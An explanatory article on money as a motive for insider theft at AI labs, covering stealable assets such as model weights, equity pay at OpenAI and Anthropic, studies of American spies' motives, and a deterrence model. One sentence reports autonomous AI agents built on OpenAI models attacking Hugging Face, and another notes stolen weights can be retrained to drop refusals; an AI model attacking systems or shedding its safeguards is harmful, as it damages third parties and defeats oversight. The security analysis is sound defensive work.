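# Compensation, equity and financial motives for insider theft at AI labs

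## What could be stolen from an AI lab, and how are its staff paid?

Insider theft at an AI lab happens when someone whose job gives them access to confidential information copies, sells or shares it without permission. AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable AI models. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the company's systems or premises, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff. Much of what insiders handle legally counts as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is not public and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

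Money is an obvious motive for stealing such things, but AI lab employees are among the best paid in the history of business, and they receive much of their pay as company stock that they would lose along with the job. A researcher with several million dollars of stock still to come has a reason to refuse a bribe, but may also have access to files worth far more than the stock. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights of a leading model, the files of numbers that hold what it has learned, as "potentially worth billions". This is a judgement by security specialists, not a market price, and several of them disclose that they work for a company that sells security services to AI labs. Even if their estimate is ten times too high, the weights are worth far more than the people near them are paid.

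### What an insider could take

A model's weights are the numerical values that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable chips can run the model without paying for the research, data and computing time that went into it. They can also train it further so that it no longer refuses to help with, for instance, a cyberattack. The leading labs do not publish the size of their models, but a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The main difficulty is getting that much data past a lab's monitoring.

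Labs also hold models that they have not released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) identifies two ways these models increase the risk from insiders. A malicious employee could use them as powerful tools, and the models are also valuable targets for copying. The paper argues that they do not add to the risk from outside hackers, because an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one and may be harder.

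A buyer with plenty of chips and engineers might prefer a lab's training methods. These include how to choose and clean the data, how to reward a model for good work, how to keep tens of thousands of chips running together for weeks, and which promising ideas failed. Some of this knowledge is recorded in source code and internal documents, but some is only in researchers' heads. They can take it to a new employer without copying any files, which makes it hard to distinguish theft from ordinary professional experience.

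Stolen methods can also stay valuable for longer than stolen weights. A stolen model gets no better after the theft, while the lab that made it goes on to train better ones. A method helps the buyer train later models too, and it remains an advantage at least until other labs discover or publish it.

A thief could also take business information such as release dates, chip orders, customer lists and unpublished financial results. It is of little use for building a model, but a competitor could use it to time a launch, and once a lab has listed on the stock market, an outsider could trade on it.

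The likely buyer depends on what is stolen. A foreign government might want model weights for its military or its own AI industry. A rival company has more use for methods, which it can often get lawfully by hiring the people who know them. Criminals might want a model without safeguards, or customer data they could use to extort the lab. Some insiders need no buyer because they plan to start their own company.

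Anthropic has delayed training to protect its model weights, which gives a rough idea of how much it values them. In the prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026, the company disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that on 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pre-training of the next frontier model would wait until January, at least six weeks later than planned, partly to improve weight security. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest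 frontier model to address security* (2026) gives a different account of that announcement, in which the company delayed a model's public release and limited employees' use of it.

The precaution was expensive, whichever stage the company postponed. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $3.7 billion a month, and warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors. But this protection works against hackers as well as staff, so the delays reflect the company's worry about theft in general and can't be used to judge how much it distrusts its own people.

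### The public record on weight theft

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have come to light since, as of early December 2026.

Model weights have got out without their owner's permission. In March 2023, someone posted online the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had been sharing with approved researchers. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models. Whether these leaks count as theft depends partly on the definition. No sign of a sale emerged in either case, so they reveal little about money as a motive. The Mistral leak does show that an insider with access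 to a lab's weights may work for someone other than the lab.

Thefts may have happened despite the lack of recorded cases. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A government that had obtained a rival country's best model would have good reason to keep it secret, and a company that had lost one might not want to tell its customers and shareholders. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the law does not always require a company to report an AI security incident. Its example is a break-in, not a theft by staff. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, were responsible.

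The insider cases that have reached the courts concern other material. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on hidden sabotage of AI models, includes two. The Department of Justice charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets to start his own AI company in China, and a jury has since convicted him. Yahoo sued one of its engineers in a separate intellectual property dispute. The conviction shows that a well-paid engineer at a leading AI company did steal, but not how often this happens, because prosecutors can only bring cases that somebody detects.

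### How the pay works

An offer from a lab normally includes cash and stock. The cash is a salary and sometimes a bonus, which may be a yearly reward for performance or a single payment for signing. Employees can spend the cash as soon as they receive it, but they may have to wait years to own the stock and longer still to sell it.

The stock part usually consists of stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option, called the exercise price. If the exercise price is $3 and the share later trades at $83, the holder can pay $3 and gain $80. If the share falls to $2, the option isn't worth using. An RSU is a promise to deliver one share once the employee has met certain conditions. The employee pays nothing for it, so it has some value as long as the share does.

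The main condition on granted stock is time, because it becomes the employee's own on a schedule called vesting. Employees who leave or are dismissed lose their unvested equity, the stock that is not yet theirs. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, gives the standard pattern at American start-ups as four years of vesting with a one-year cliff. With this cliff, nothing vests for twelve months, and then a quarter of the grant vests at once.

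Shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because there is no public market for them. The company may occasionally organise a tender offer, in which employees can sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. If the company lists on a stock exchange, employees usually have to wait through a lock-up, a period when existing holders may not sell, before they can sell their shares on the market. A lock-up usually lasts around six months, though companies can release some shares earlier.

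A hypothetical researcher joins a lab with a grant of 40,000 RSUs at $100 a share, worth $4 million in total. A quarter of the units vest after a one-year cliff, and another 2,500 vest every three months after that. For now, this example assumes that the share price stays constant.

| Month | Vested | Unvested | Sellable if the lab is private and holds no tender offer | Sellable if the lab is listed and the lock-up is over |
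| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | $0 | $4 million | $0 | $0 |
| 18 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million | $0 | $1.5 million |
| 48 | $4 million | $0 | $0 | $4 million |

At month 6 the researcher owns no shares, and anyone who loses the job then leaves with only the salary. At month 18 the researcher has $1.5 million on paper but may be unable to raise the deposit on a house. If the lab then holds a tender offer and lets each person sell a fifth of what has vested, the researcher can sell 3,000 shares for $300,000 before tax. At month 48 the whole grant has vested, but a researcher at a private lab, or one still inside a lock-up, may have no way to sell the rest. At many private companies, RSUs also do not become shares until the company lists or is sold. In that case the $1.5 million at month 18 is a claim on future shares.

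OpenAI dropped its cliff in December 2025. Under monthly vesting from the first day, the same researcher would own $500,000 of stock at month 6 and have $3.5 million still to vest. Walker, who studies start-up pay at the share-management company Carta, reads the change as a response to competition for scarce talent. On this reading, OpenAI worries more about losing a good recruit than about someone leaving after six months with a large sum. Start-ups had used the cliff for decades to retain staff, and without it employees lose less by leaving early.

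The amount at stake changes with the share price. If the price triples by month 18, the 25,000 unvested units are worth $7.5 million instead of $2.5 million. If it halves, they are worth $1.25 million. So the figure in an offer letter is a poor guide to what a person would lose by getting caught two years later.

That loss, called forfeitable pay here, matters most for the question of theft. It is all the future pay and stock that an employee would lose if caught stealing, made up of unvested equity plus the salary, bonuses and later grants that the job would have brought. Vested shares normally stay with the employee even after a dismissal, unless the contract has a clawback, a term that lets the employer cancel or recover pay after misconduct. The table therefore shows forfeitable stock shrinking to zero over four years while the researcher grows richer. In practice, companies tend to give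 good employees new grants before the old ones finish vesting, so that they always have some unvested stock.

A competitor can also offer a recruit a make-whole award, which is pay that replaces the unvested equity they give up by leaving their old employer. Unvested stock is much less of a reason to stay for an employee who can get such an award. It is still a reason not to get caught stealing, since few employers would replace equity that a recruit lost by being fired.

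### Current pay at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across roughly 4,000 people, or about $6 billion in total. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, takes the average from the *Wall Street Journal* and calls it the highest of any major technology start-up in recent history. The closest earlier example was Google around the time it went public in the early 2000s, at about a sixth as much after adjusting for inflation. Fore puts OpenAI's stock pay at 46.2% of its revenue. Salaries for many of the company's jobs start at over $200,000 on top of the stock.

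The $1.5 million is an accounting expense, and no one received it as cash. Under US accounting rules, a company estimates a stock award's value when granting it, then spreads that amount over the period in which the employee earns it. The hypothetical $4 million grant would appear in the accounts as about $1 million a year, even if the share price later tripled or halved, or the researcher was never able to sell a share.

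The average also doesn't show how much each person gets. If one person in a team of ten receives $10.5 million of stock and the other nine receive $500,000 each, the average is $1.5 million, though nobody receives that amount. Pay at a lab is probably uneven in a similar way. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told *Fortune* in 2025 that research scientists at well-established start-ups could get grants of $2 million to $4 million. Offers to a few star researchers that year reportedly exceeded $100 million.

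Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a share sale, on 26 October. Its shares began trading on 19 November at a listing price of $83. The final prospectus shows about 1.77 billion shares under outstanding options and 1.03 billion under RSUs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). At the listing price, these shares are worth $232.5 billion, an average of $43.9 million for each of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September.

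That number is the market value of all Anthropic's outstanding awards, including options it granted when the company was worth a small fraction of what it is now. OpenAI's $1.5 million is the cost of one year's stock pay, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that Anthropic pays thirty times as much.

The $43.9 million average is a rough measure of what each employee holds. It doesn't subtract tax or the cost of exercising the options, which averages $2.91 each and totals about $5.2 billion. It may include options held by former employees, although the headcount covers only current staff, and it excludes shares that employees already owned outright. None of the RSUs had met their time condition on the day of the listing, so holders would lose all of them by leaving. At $83 a share, those units were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. This figure is more useful for the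 question of theft than the $43.9 million, but it is also an average, and the filing doesn't break down who holds what.

Outside estimates give a rough picture of how holdings are distributed among employees. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites calculations by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each. Those figures put the median employee's holding near $10 million, about a quarter of the average. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, cites a CNBC count of at least 400 people with $100 million or more. Both counts rest on modelling, so they are approximate. In both, a few hundred early employees hold a very large share of the total.

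Even these fortunes were mostly on paper, because non-founder employees could sell only up to a tenth of their stock on the first day of trading. The shares opened that day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which reduced the value of the outstanding awards by about $40 billion, or some $7.6 million per employee.

### Insiders with little or no stock

Recent hires have financial reasons both to steal and not to. Someone who joined Anthropic shortly before the listing owns little or none of their grant so far, and if the shares fall, the grant may never be worth the amount in the offer letter. They may also have arrived with debts and no savings. But they could still lose almost the entire grant if they were caught stealing.

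Interns have less at stake. OpenAI has advertised a software engineering internship at $60 an hour, or $28,800 for twelve full-time weeks. Junior staff can still do serious damage. The TrojAI report mentions a Chinese press account, relayed by Reuters, of an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of AI models by altering code. The allegation is of sabotage, not theft, and few details are public.

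The sharpest divide in compensation may be between a lab's employees and its outside workers, rather than between researchers and everyone else. Hill.com estimates that nearly every Anthropic employee became a millionaire on paper with the listing, which would include many office and support staff. Contractors working alongside them normally get no stock, and neither do the technicians who replace parts in a data centre, a cloud provider's engineers, or the guards and cleaners a lab hires through an outside firm. Some of these workers have physical access to the machines that store the weights.

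Data workers, who label examples and grade answers used to train models, are at the low end of the pay range. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI through an outsourcing company took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. A full-time year at the higher rate comes to $4,160. OpenAI's average stock pay for 2025 is about 360 times that, although the two figures are some years apart. Data workers do not normally have access to model weights, but they see training data and grading instructions, from which a competitor can still learn something about a lab's methods.

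Low pay becomes a security problem when workers have access to something valuable, as happened at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. In May 2025 the company disclosed that criminals had bribed outsourced support agents outside the United States to copy customer records. These agents worked for other companies, so however much Coinbase paid its own engineers, it did not make the agents more expensive to bribe. The agents could not move customers' money, but the records let the criminals pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending it. The criminals then demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused, and estimated that repairs and refunds would cost between $180 million and $400 million.

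The number of outsiders with deep access to the labs is also growing, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic has brought in staff from METR, which tests what AI models can do, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Johnson reports that they have "employee-like access" to its models. Access to a model is not the same as access to its weights, and nothing suggests that any of these evaluators has misused their access. But their own employers pay them, and they hold no Anthropic stock that the company could threaten to take away.

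The size of an equity grant hardly matters to someone who took the job in order to steal, because they never expected to stay for the stock. Gekker and colleagues warn that governments get their own people hired at AI companies, including through remote jobs obtained by deception, as well as recruiting people who already work there, and that ordinary background checks are not enough to stop them. An employee hired in good faith, by contrast, has a career and four years of vesting to weigh against a bribe.

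## How often do spies act for money, and how much are they paid?

The known thefts from AI labs are too few to show how often money is the motive. Espionage against governments has a much longer record, and it is similar in that an employer trusts someone with secrets that an outsider would pay for. Researchers have studied it most closely in the United States, using court papers, press reports and interviews with spies in prison.

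The fullest public study is Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), written for the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, a US Defense Department body that researches how to vet people who handle secrets. It covers 209 American citizens who committed espionage or a closely related offence. Courts convicted most of them, but the study also includes people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, if the evidence against them was clear. Coders used newspapers, biographies and other open sources to record each person's job, motives, payment and punishment.

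### Money as a motive

Herbig divided the 209 people into three cohorts by when they began spying. When someone had several motives, the coders chose one as primary. The main motive besides money was divided loyalties, meaning that the offender put another country or cause before the United States.

| | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
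| Money was the only or primary motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Money was the only motive | 29% | 35% | 10% |
| Money played any part | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Divided loyalties were the only or primary motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Received nothing, where payment is known | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Received $100,000 or more, where payment is known | 19% | 7% | 6% |

Money was the most common main motive in every period, but since 1990 it has led divided loyalties by only one person, 25 to 24.

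The row for money playing any part divides Herbig's counts by the number of spies, and more than half of recent spies wanted money to some degree. Herbig instead divides by all the motives that coders recorded, which gives 28% for the latest cohort. A spy with three motives counts three times in that total, so each motive looks rarer than it was.

The fall in money as the only motive, from 35% to 10%, is also less dramatic than it looks, because coders found a single motive for 44 of the 68 people in the first cohort but only 22 of the 67 in the last. Among people with a single motive, money's share was 45% before 1980, 76% in the 1980s and 32% afterwards. Recent spies may have been more likely to have several motives, or the coders may have had more evidence about them.

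About one person a year began spying mainly for money before 1980, nearly five a year did so in the 1980s, and the rate since has been about one a year, though more recent cases may still come to light. The 1980s were unusual because a wave of young servicemen tried to sell secrets. Of the 35 spies in uniform who began in that decade, 28 held junior or middle enlisted ranks. Investigators stopped 39% of the decade's spies before they had passed on anything, compared with 9% of earlier spies.

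Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, link spying by enlisted personnel to low pay. They found that 71% of the enlisted personnel in their sample acted solely for money, many to pay debts or live more stylishly, and they describe military pay as meagre until it rose in the early 1980s. But spying surged in the 1980s, so the pay rises are not good evidence that higher pay deters spying.

Detection changed at about the same time, so the rises may still have had an effect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a court that could authorise wiretaps in secret. Attorneys general approved an average of 177 national security surveillances a year between 1965 and 1974, while the new court approved about 530 a year between 1980 and 1994. Taylor and Snow count at least 16 people since 1976 who telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets, and in every case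 the FBI reached them first. Some of the money-seekers of the 1980s may be people earlier investigators would have missed.

Overall, Taylor and Snow found money to be the primary motive about as often as Herbig did. They studied 139 Americans charged with spying during the Cold War or just after it. Money was the primary motive in 55.4% of the cases and at least a contributing one in 62.6%, while ideology was primary in 23.7%. In Herbig's first two cohorts combined, money was the only or primary motive for 77 of 142 people, or 54%. But the two studies share many cases, and Taylor and Snow relied partly on earlier work by the research centre that published Herbig's study, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent samples would give.

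### What spies earned

Most spies made little or nothing. Herbig had payment information for 172 of the 209 people, and 94 of those 172 received no money. Of the 78 who were paid, 60 got less than $100,000. Only four made $1 million or more: Larry Wu-Tai Chin, who spied for China; John Walker and Aldrich Ames, who spied for the Soviet Union; and Clyde Conrad, who sold army secrets to Hungary and Czechoslovakia. All four began before 1990.

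The payment bands are not adjusted for inflation. A spy paid $10,000 in 1960 could buy what would cost more than $100,000 today. Because later payments were in dollars that bought less, payments fell more in real terms than the table shows.

Spies who were never paid may still have wanted money. Investigators intercepted 46 of the 94 unpaid spies before they could hand anything over. Another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not ask for payment. The remaining 24 probably include people who gave secrets to a lover, a friend or a journalist.

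Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer working on hard-to-detect radar at the defence company Northrop, was in serious financial trouble. In 1984 he offered documents for $25,000 to a man he thought was a KGB officer but who worked for the FBI. He later explained that he had no idea how to rob a bank. He received a life sentence. Taylor and Snow count people who tried to sell secrets as acting for money, even if they were never paid.

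Interception explains only part of the decline in payment. Assuming only people who delivered something got paid, 27 of the 45 who delivered in the 1980s received money, compared with 16 of 48 since 1990. Payment is unknown for 17 people in the latest cohort, so the real gap may be smaller. Part of the gap comes from the growing number of people who spied for a country or cause they believed in.

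Being paid doesn't prove that someone spied for money. Taylor and Snow report that intelligence services train their officers to introduce payment as early as possible, because a signed receipt creates something like a contract and gives the officer more control over the spy. By their account, Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, first approached Israel out of sympathy and was then drawn by a promise of $30,000 a year.

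*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), an earlier edition of the study, found that 34%, 59% and 81% of spies in the three cohorts received nothing. The first two figures barely differ from those in the 2017 edition, but the third is higher. It is based on only 27 people, 22 of them unpaid, because the latest cohort then had 37 members and payment was unknown for ten. By 2017 the cohort had grown to 67, with payment known for 50, and the number who had been paid had risen from five to 16. Some of the people added had begun spying before 2008 but were not yet publicly known at that time.

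The 2008 and 2017 editions both count 26 spies in the 1980s whose sole motive was money, but they give different percentages. The 2008 figure is 74% because Herbig divided by the 35 people who had just one motive, and the 2017 figure is 35% because Herbig divided by everyone in the cohort. Washingtonian magazine took the 74% to mean that three-quarters of all the decade's spies acted solely for money, which is about twice the true share.

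The additional cases overturned one of the main conclusions of 2008. At that time, among spies who had begun since 1990, 17 were motivated by divided loyalties and ten by money. The Associated Press (2008) reported that ideology was increasingly replacing money as the motive, and that none of the 11 spies who had begun since 2000 had been paid, although five had hoped to be. By 2017, with 30 more people counted, money was narrowly ahead. The cohorts are so small that a few newly discovered spies can change which motive is most common.

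### Why one motive rarely explains a case

A common scheme divides spies' motives into money, ideology, coercion and ego, often shortened to MICE. Herbig's finer categories separate out disgruntlement, thrills and ingratiation, which means spying to win or keep another person's favour. Ingratiation played some part for 22 of the 67 people in the latest cohort, and a desire for recognition did for 18. Coercion has nearly disappeared as a motive, and Herbig found nobody who began spying after 1979 mainly because of it.

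The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, is hard to classify by motive. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for China, befriended him, took him to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling and gave him cash for a classified report. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan. He was also thinking of leaving the government, and Kuo had offered him a partnership in a defence consulting firm. Herbig ranks money first among his motives, followed by ingratiation and the hope of advancing his career. A researcher who gave more weight to the partnership might have ranked them differently.

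Some critics think the usual categories of motive miss how recruitment works. Herbig describes a 2013 study by Burkett that applies the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of influence to recruiting spies. One of these principles is reciprocity. A recruiter does the target a small favour, the target feels obliged to return it, and the exchanges gradually become more sensitive. By the time the recruiter offers money, the target may need it, but would also be letting down a friend by refusing.

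In Project Slammer, which ran from 1985 to 1998, psychologists, psychiatrists and investigators from eight US agencies interviewed 45 convicted spies. The interviews lasted 14 hours on average, according to MITRE's *Insider Threat Psycho-social Indicator Research*, and the team also spoke to 38 relatives, colleagues and others close to 26 of the spies. The project aimed to understand and deter espionage, according to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990). Many of the spies thought of themselves as special and deserving, and came to see espionage as the easiest way out of their difficulties.

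Long interviews can uncover things that newspaper reports miss, but convicted spies have good reason to explain their actions in a flattering way. Herbig therefore prefers evidence from the time of the crime, though for some people only the later account exists. The interviews also leave out spies who got away with it. CIA's *Understanding Espionage*, a plan for such research, restricts the subjects to spies who have been caught, tried and convicted.

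The psychiatrist David Charney argues that money is usually a surface motive. He bases this on clinical interviews with Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen, both of the FBI, and Brian Regan, who tried to sell satellite intelligence. All three wanted money, but Charney thinks they were driven by an intolerable feeling of personal failure, which he believes affects men in particular. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney 2016) contrasts psychological explanations with an older tradition that treated traitors simply as wicked.

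Hanssen's letters give this view some support. He took money from Moscow, but he also begged his handlers not to ignore him, and Herbig compares his tone to a lover's fear of rejection. Still, three men are a small basis for a general theory. Plenty of people feel like failures and very few of them become spies, so the feeling alone can't explain spying. If Charney is even partly right, high pay offers less protection than it seems to, because people tend to judge their success against their colleagues and their own expectations. An engineer with $2 million in stock may feel like a failure in an office where others have $100 million.

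Ursula Wilder, a psychologist who has written two essays on the subject for the CIA, gives circumstances a larger role. In her account, a troubled personality, a personal crisis and an easy opportunity combine, and each can make the others worse. Her first essay, from 2003, does not cover leaking, which was not yet a leading threat. The second covers both spying and leaking, and considers how the internet, mobile devices and social media have changed them.

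Herbig's data contain many such crises. Sources reported trouble with debt for 68 of the 209 people, marital problems for 20 and a new extramarital affair for 20, with some people counted more than once. An immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the spying in 16 cases. These numbers are incomplete, because reporters don't always look into a spy's finances or marriage. They also don't show how much debt raises the risk of spying, which matters to employers who screen for debt. Measuring that would require knowing how many people with the same access had similar debts and never spied.

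### Aldrich Ames and Kendall Myers

Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. He was in debt and thought $50,000 would solve the problem. He later described his plan as a scam to get money out of the KGB. But he kept spying until his arrest in February 1994, and by Taylor and Snow's figures he earned at least $1,397,300. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house while his salary was $62,000 a year. His information led to the deaths of at least ten people.

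Debt may explain why Ames started spying, but it can't explain why he continued long after he could have paid it off. In a later interview, he said the money mattered to him because "it said Rick Ames was not a failure." This fits Charney's theory well, although it is also a more sympathetic explanation than greed. A larger salary might have prevented the first sale, but it is harder to say what salary would have given Ames the sense of success he wanted.

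Kendall Myers needed money much less. He came from a wealthy Washington family and was a great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell. Cuban intelligence recruited him and his wife, Gwendolyn, in the late 1970s and told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He became a European analyst at the State Department, where he memorised documents or took notes on them. Gwendolyn, who never had access to secrets herself, transcribed the material and sometimes passed it to a Cuban agent by swapping shopping carts in a supermarket.

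Kendall Myers and his wife spied for Cuba for about 30 years and took no payment. They were caught in 2009, after an FBI agent posed as a Cuban officer who wanted them to resume spying. At his sentencing, Myers told the court that they had wanted to help the Cuban people defend their revolution. He received a life sentence, and the couple had to forfeit his government salary and their sailboat. Myers valued his job partly for the access it gave him, so a higher salary would have done little to change his mind.

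### How far the findings apply to AI labs

All these studies describe spies who were found out, and people who spy for money may be easier to find. They have to approach a buyer, who may be an undercover agent, and spending the proceeds can attract attention. Robert Haguewood, one of the spies in Taylor and Snow's sample, told a stranger in a bar, an off-duty policeman, that he wanted to sell secrets to the Soviets. By contrast, Ana Montes, a Pentagon intelligence analyst, spied for Cuba for some 17 years. A CIA review of Michael Sulick's book *American Spies* reports his view that she escaped notice for so long partly because she took no money. The published figures may therefore overstate the share of spies who act for money. This bias could be weaker at an AI lab, because a house bought for cash looks less suspicious when many colleagues have recently become rich.

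Classifying motives would be a particular problem at a lab. Taylor and Snow classed people who sold secrets because they resented their low pay as disgruntled rather than greedy. By that rule, a researcher who sold training methods after a disappointing stock grant would not count as acting for money, even though a larger grant might have prevented the theft. Herbig acknowledges that ranking one person's motives is subjective.

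Herbig's latest cohort also contains a wider range of offences. Classic espionage, in which someone passes national defence secrets to a foreign government, accounts for 94% and 95% of the first two cohorts but only 78% of the third. The rest of the third consists of leaks, export violations, economic espionage and work as an unregistered foreign agent. People who leak to the press seldom expect to be paid, so including them lowers the share of offenders who acted mainly for money. That share is 37% for the whole cohort, but it would be about 48% for the classic spies if none of the added offenders had acted mainly for money. The true figure for classic spies is probably between the two, since some people break export laws for profit. These counts mostly exclude employees who copy files to use in a new job at a rival, although they may be the more common problem for a lab.

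The largest difference between these spies and AI lab staff is in what they stood to lose. Most of the spies were soldiers, civil servants, contractors or people in ordinary jobs, including a truck driver and a pizza parlour clerk. The closest matches to lab staff are engineers at defence companies, such as Cavanagh. William Bell of Hughes Aircraft sold weapons technology to Polish intelligence, and after his arrest in 1981 he called himself a fool who had needed money. John Charlton, who left Lockheed unhappy with his retirement terms, tried to sell naval secrets for $100,000. Nothing suggests any of these men was waiting for millions of dollars in stock. Cavanagh's asking price of $25,000 would be roughly $80,000 today, about three weeks of average stock pay at OpenAI in 2025.

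Even a perfect record of spies' motives would not show how much high pay reduces the risk, because it would leave out everyone who had access and stayed honest. Taylor and Snow estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever betray it. Suppose that 100 employees across an industry would steal at ordinary salaries, 50 for money and 50 for a cause. If very high pay deterred 40 of the first group and none of the second, 60 thefts would remain, only ten of them for money. Someone who studied those 60 cases might conclude that money hardly mattered, even though high pay had prevented 40 thefts.

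## Why might high pay and unvested stock deter theft?

The argument that good pay keeps employees honest comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when its expected utility is greater than that of anything else they could do with their time. Expected utility is how much each possible outcome is worth to someone, weighted by its probability and added up. On this view, criminals have much the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

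Becker concludes that crime becomes less attractive to people when they can earn more legally, and that a prison sentence of a given length costs high earners more because they lose more income while serving it.

### When theft stops paying

Suppose someone offers an insider a payment B for a copy of a lab's files. An insider who steals them has a chance p of being caught. A caught thief loses forfeitable pay W and suffers other penalties L, such as fines, legal costs and the amount the insider would pay to avoid prison. Assume for now that a caught thief also loses the payment B.

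An insider who refuses keeps W. One who accepts has a chance of 1 − p of keeping W and gaining B, and a chance of p of losing W and L and ending up without B. Compared with refusing, the average gain from theft is:

(1 − p) × B − p × (W + L)

Theft does not pay when this is negative, which happens when:

B < (p / (1 − p)) × (W + L)

The right-hand side is the smallest payment that could tempt an insider who cares only about average gains. For an insider who would forfeit $6 million of pay and face $3 million of other penalties, W + L is $9 million. The last column of the table covers an insider who keeps the payment even if caught, perhaps because the buyer paid in advance into an account abroad. The threshold is then p × (W + L).

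| Chance of being caught | Threshold if a caught thief loses the payment | Threshold if a caught thief keeps the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $91,000 | $90,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $900,000 |
| 25% | $3 million | $2.25 million |
| 50% | $9 million | $4.5 million |
| 90% | $81 million | $8.1 million |

Pay deters theft only in proportion to the odds of detection. An extra dollar of forfeitable pay raises the threshold by a dollar when the chance of detection is 50%, by 11 cents when it is 10% and by about one cent when it is 1%. A lab that catches one thief in ten would need each insider to have $81 million at stake to reach the $9 million threshold. If it caught half of them, it could reach the same threshold without raising pay.

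Deterrence depends on how likely insiders think they are to be caught, so even excellent monitoring deters little theft if nobody knows about it. Getting caught also has to lead to punishment. Olken's *Corruption Lecture 2* notes that theft from village road projects in Indonesia continued even when an audit was certain, perhaps because auditors seldom found proof of a punishable offence.

Forfeitable pay has an advantage over prison as a deterrent, because an employer can usually dismiss someone on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs to convict. Suppose the insider in the table has a 30% chance of dismissal and a 5% chance of conviction. The expected loss is $1.8 million from forfeitable pay and $150,000 from the other penalties. If a dismissed thief also loses the payment, the threshold is about $2.8 million, nearly all of it due to pay.

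The chance of being caught may also depend on how many other people are stealing. In Olken's simple model, this chance equals the share of people who are honest. For someone with $9 million to lose, theft would then have to bring in more than $81 million to be worthwhile if a tenth of the staff steal, but only more than $9 million if half do. A workplace could therefore settle into a mostly honest or a mostly dishonest state, and a temporary crackdown could permanently shift a dishonest one to honesty. At a lab, this might apply to minor copying. If many departing employees keep some of their work files, the security team can't investigate all of them, and a serious thief is harder to spot. As of his 2012 lecture, Olken knew of no evidence on whether corruption works this way.

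### Pay as a bond

The condition above extends one by Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, who were interested in why police officers and other officials take bribes. In Olken's version of their model, an official earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. An official who takes a bribe b and gets caught drops to v, and one who escapes keeps both w and b. The official is indifferent between honesty and corruption when:

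w − v = b × (1 − p) / p

This is the same threshold without the other penalties. The extra pay, w − v, works like a bond, a deposit that someone loses if they misbehave.

Only pay above what the person could earn after dismissal counts towards this bond. If a researcher expects to earn $5 million from a lab over the next four years, but could earn $1 million in that time at an ordinary software company after getting caught, W is $4 million. If another lab would hire the researcher immediately on the same terms, W is zero, however high the pay.

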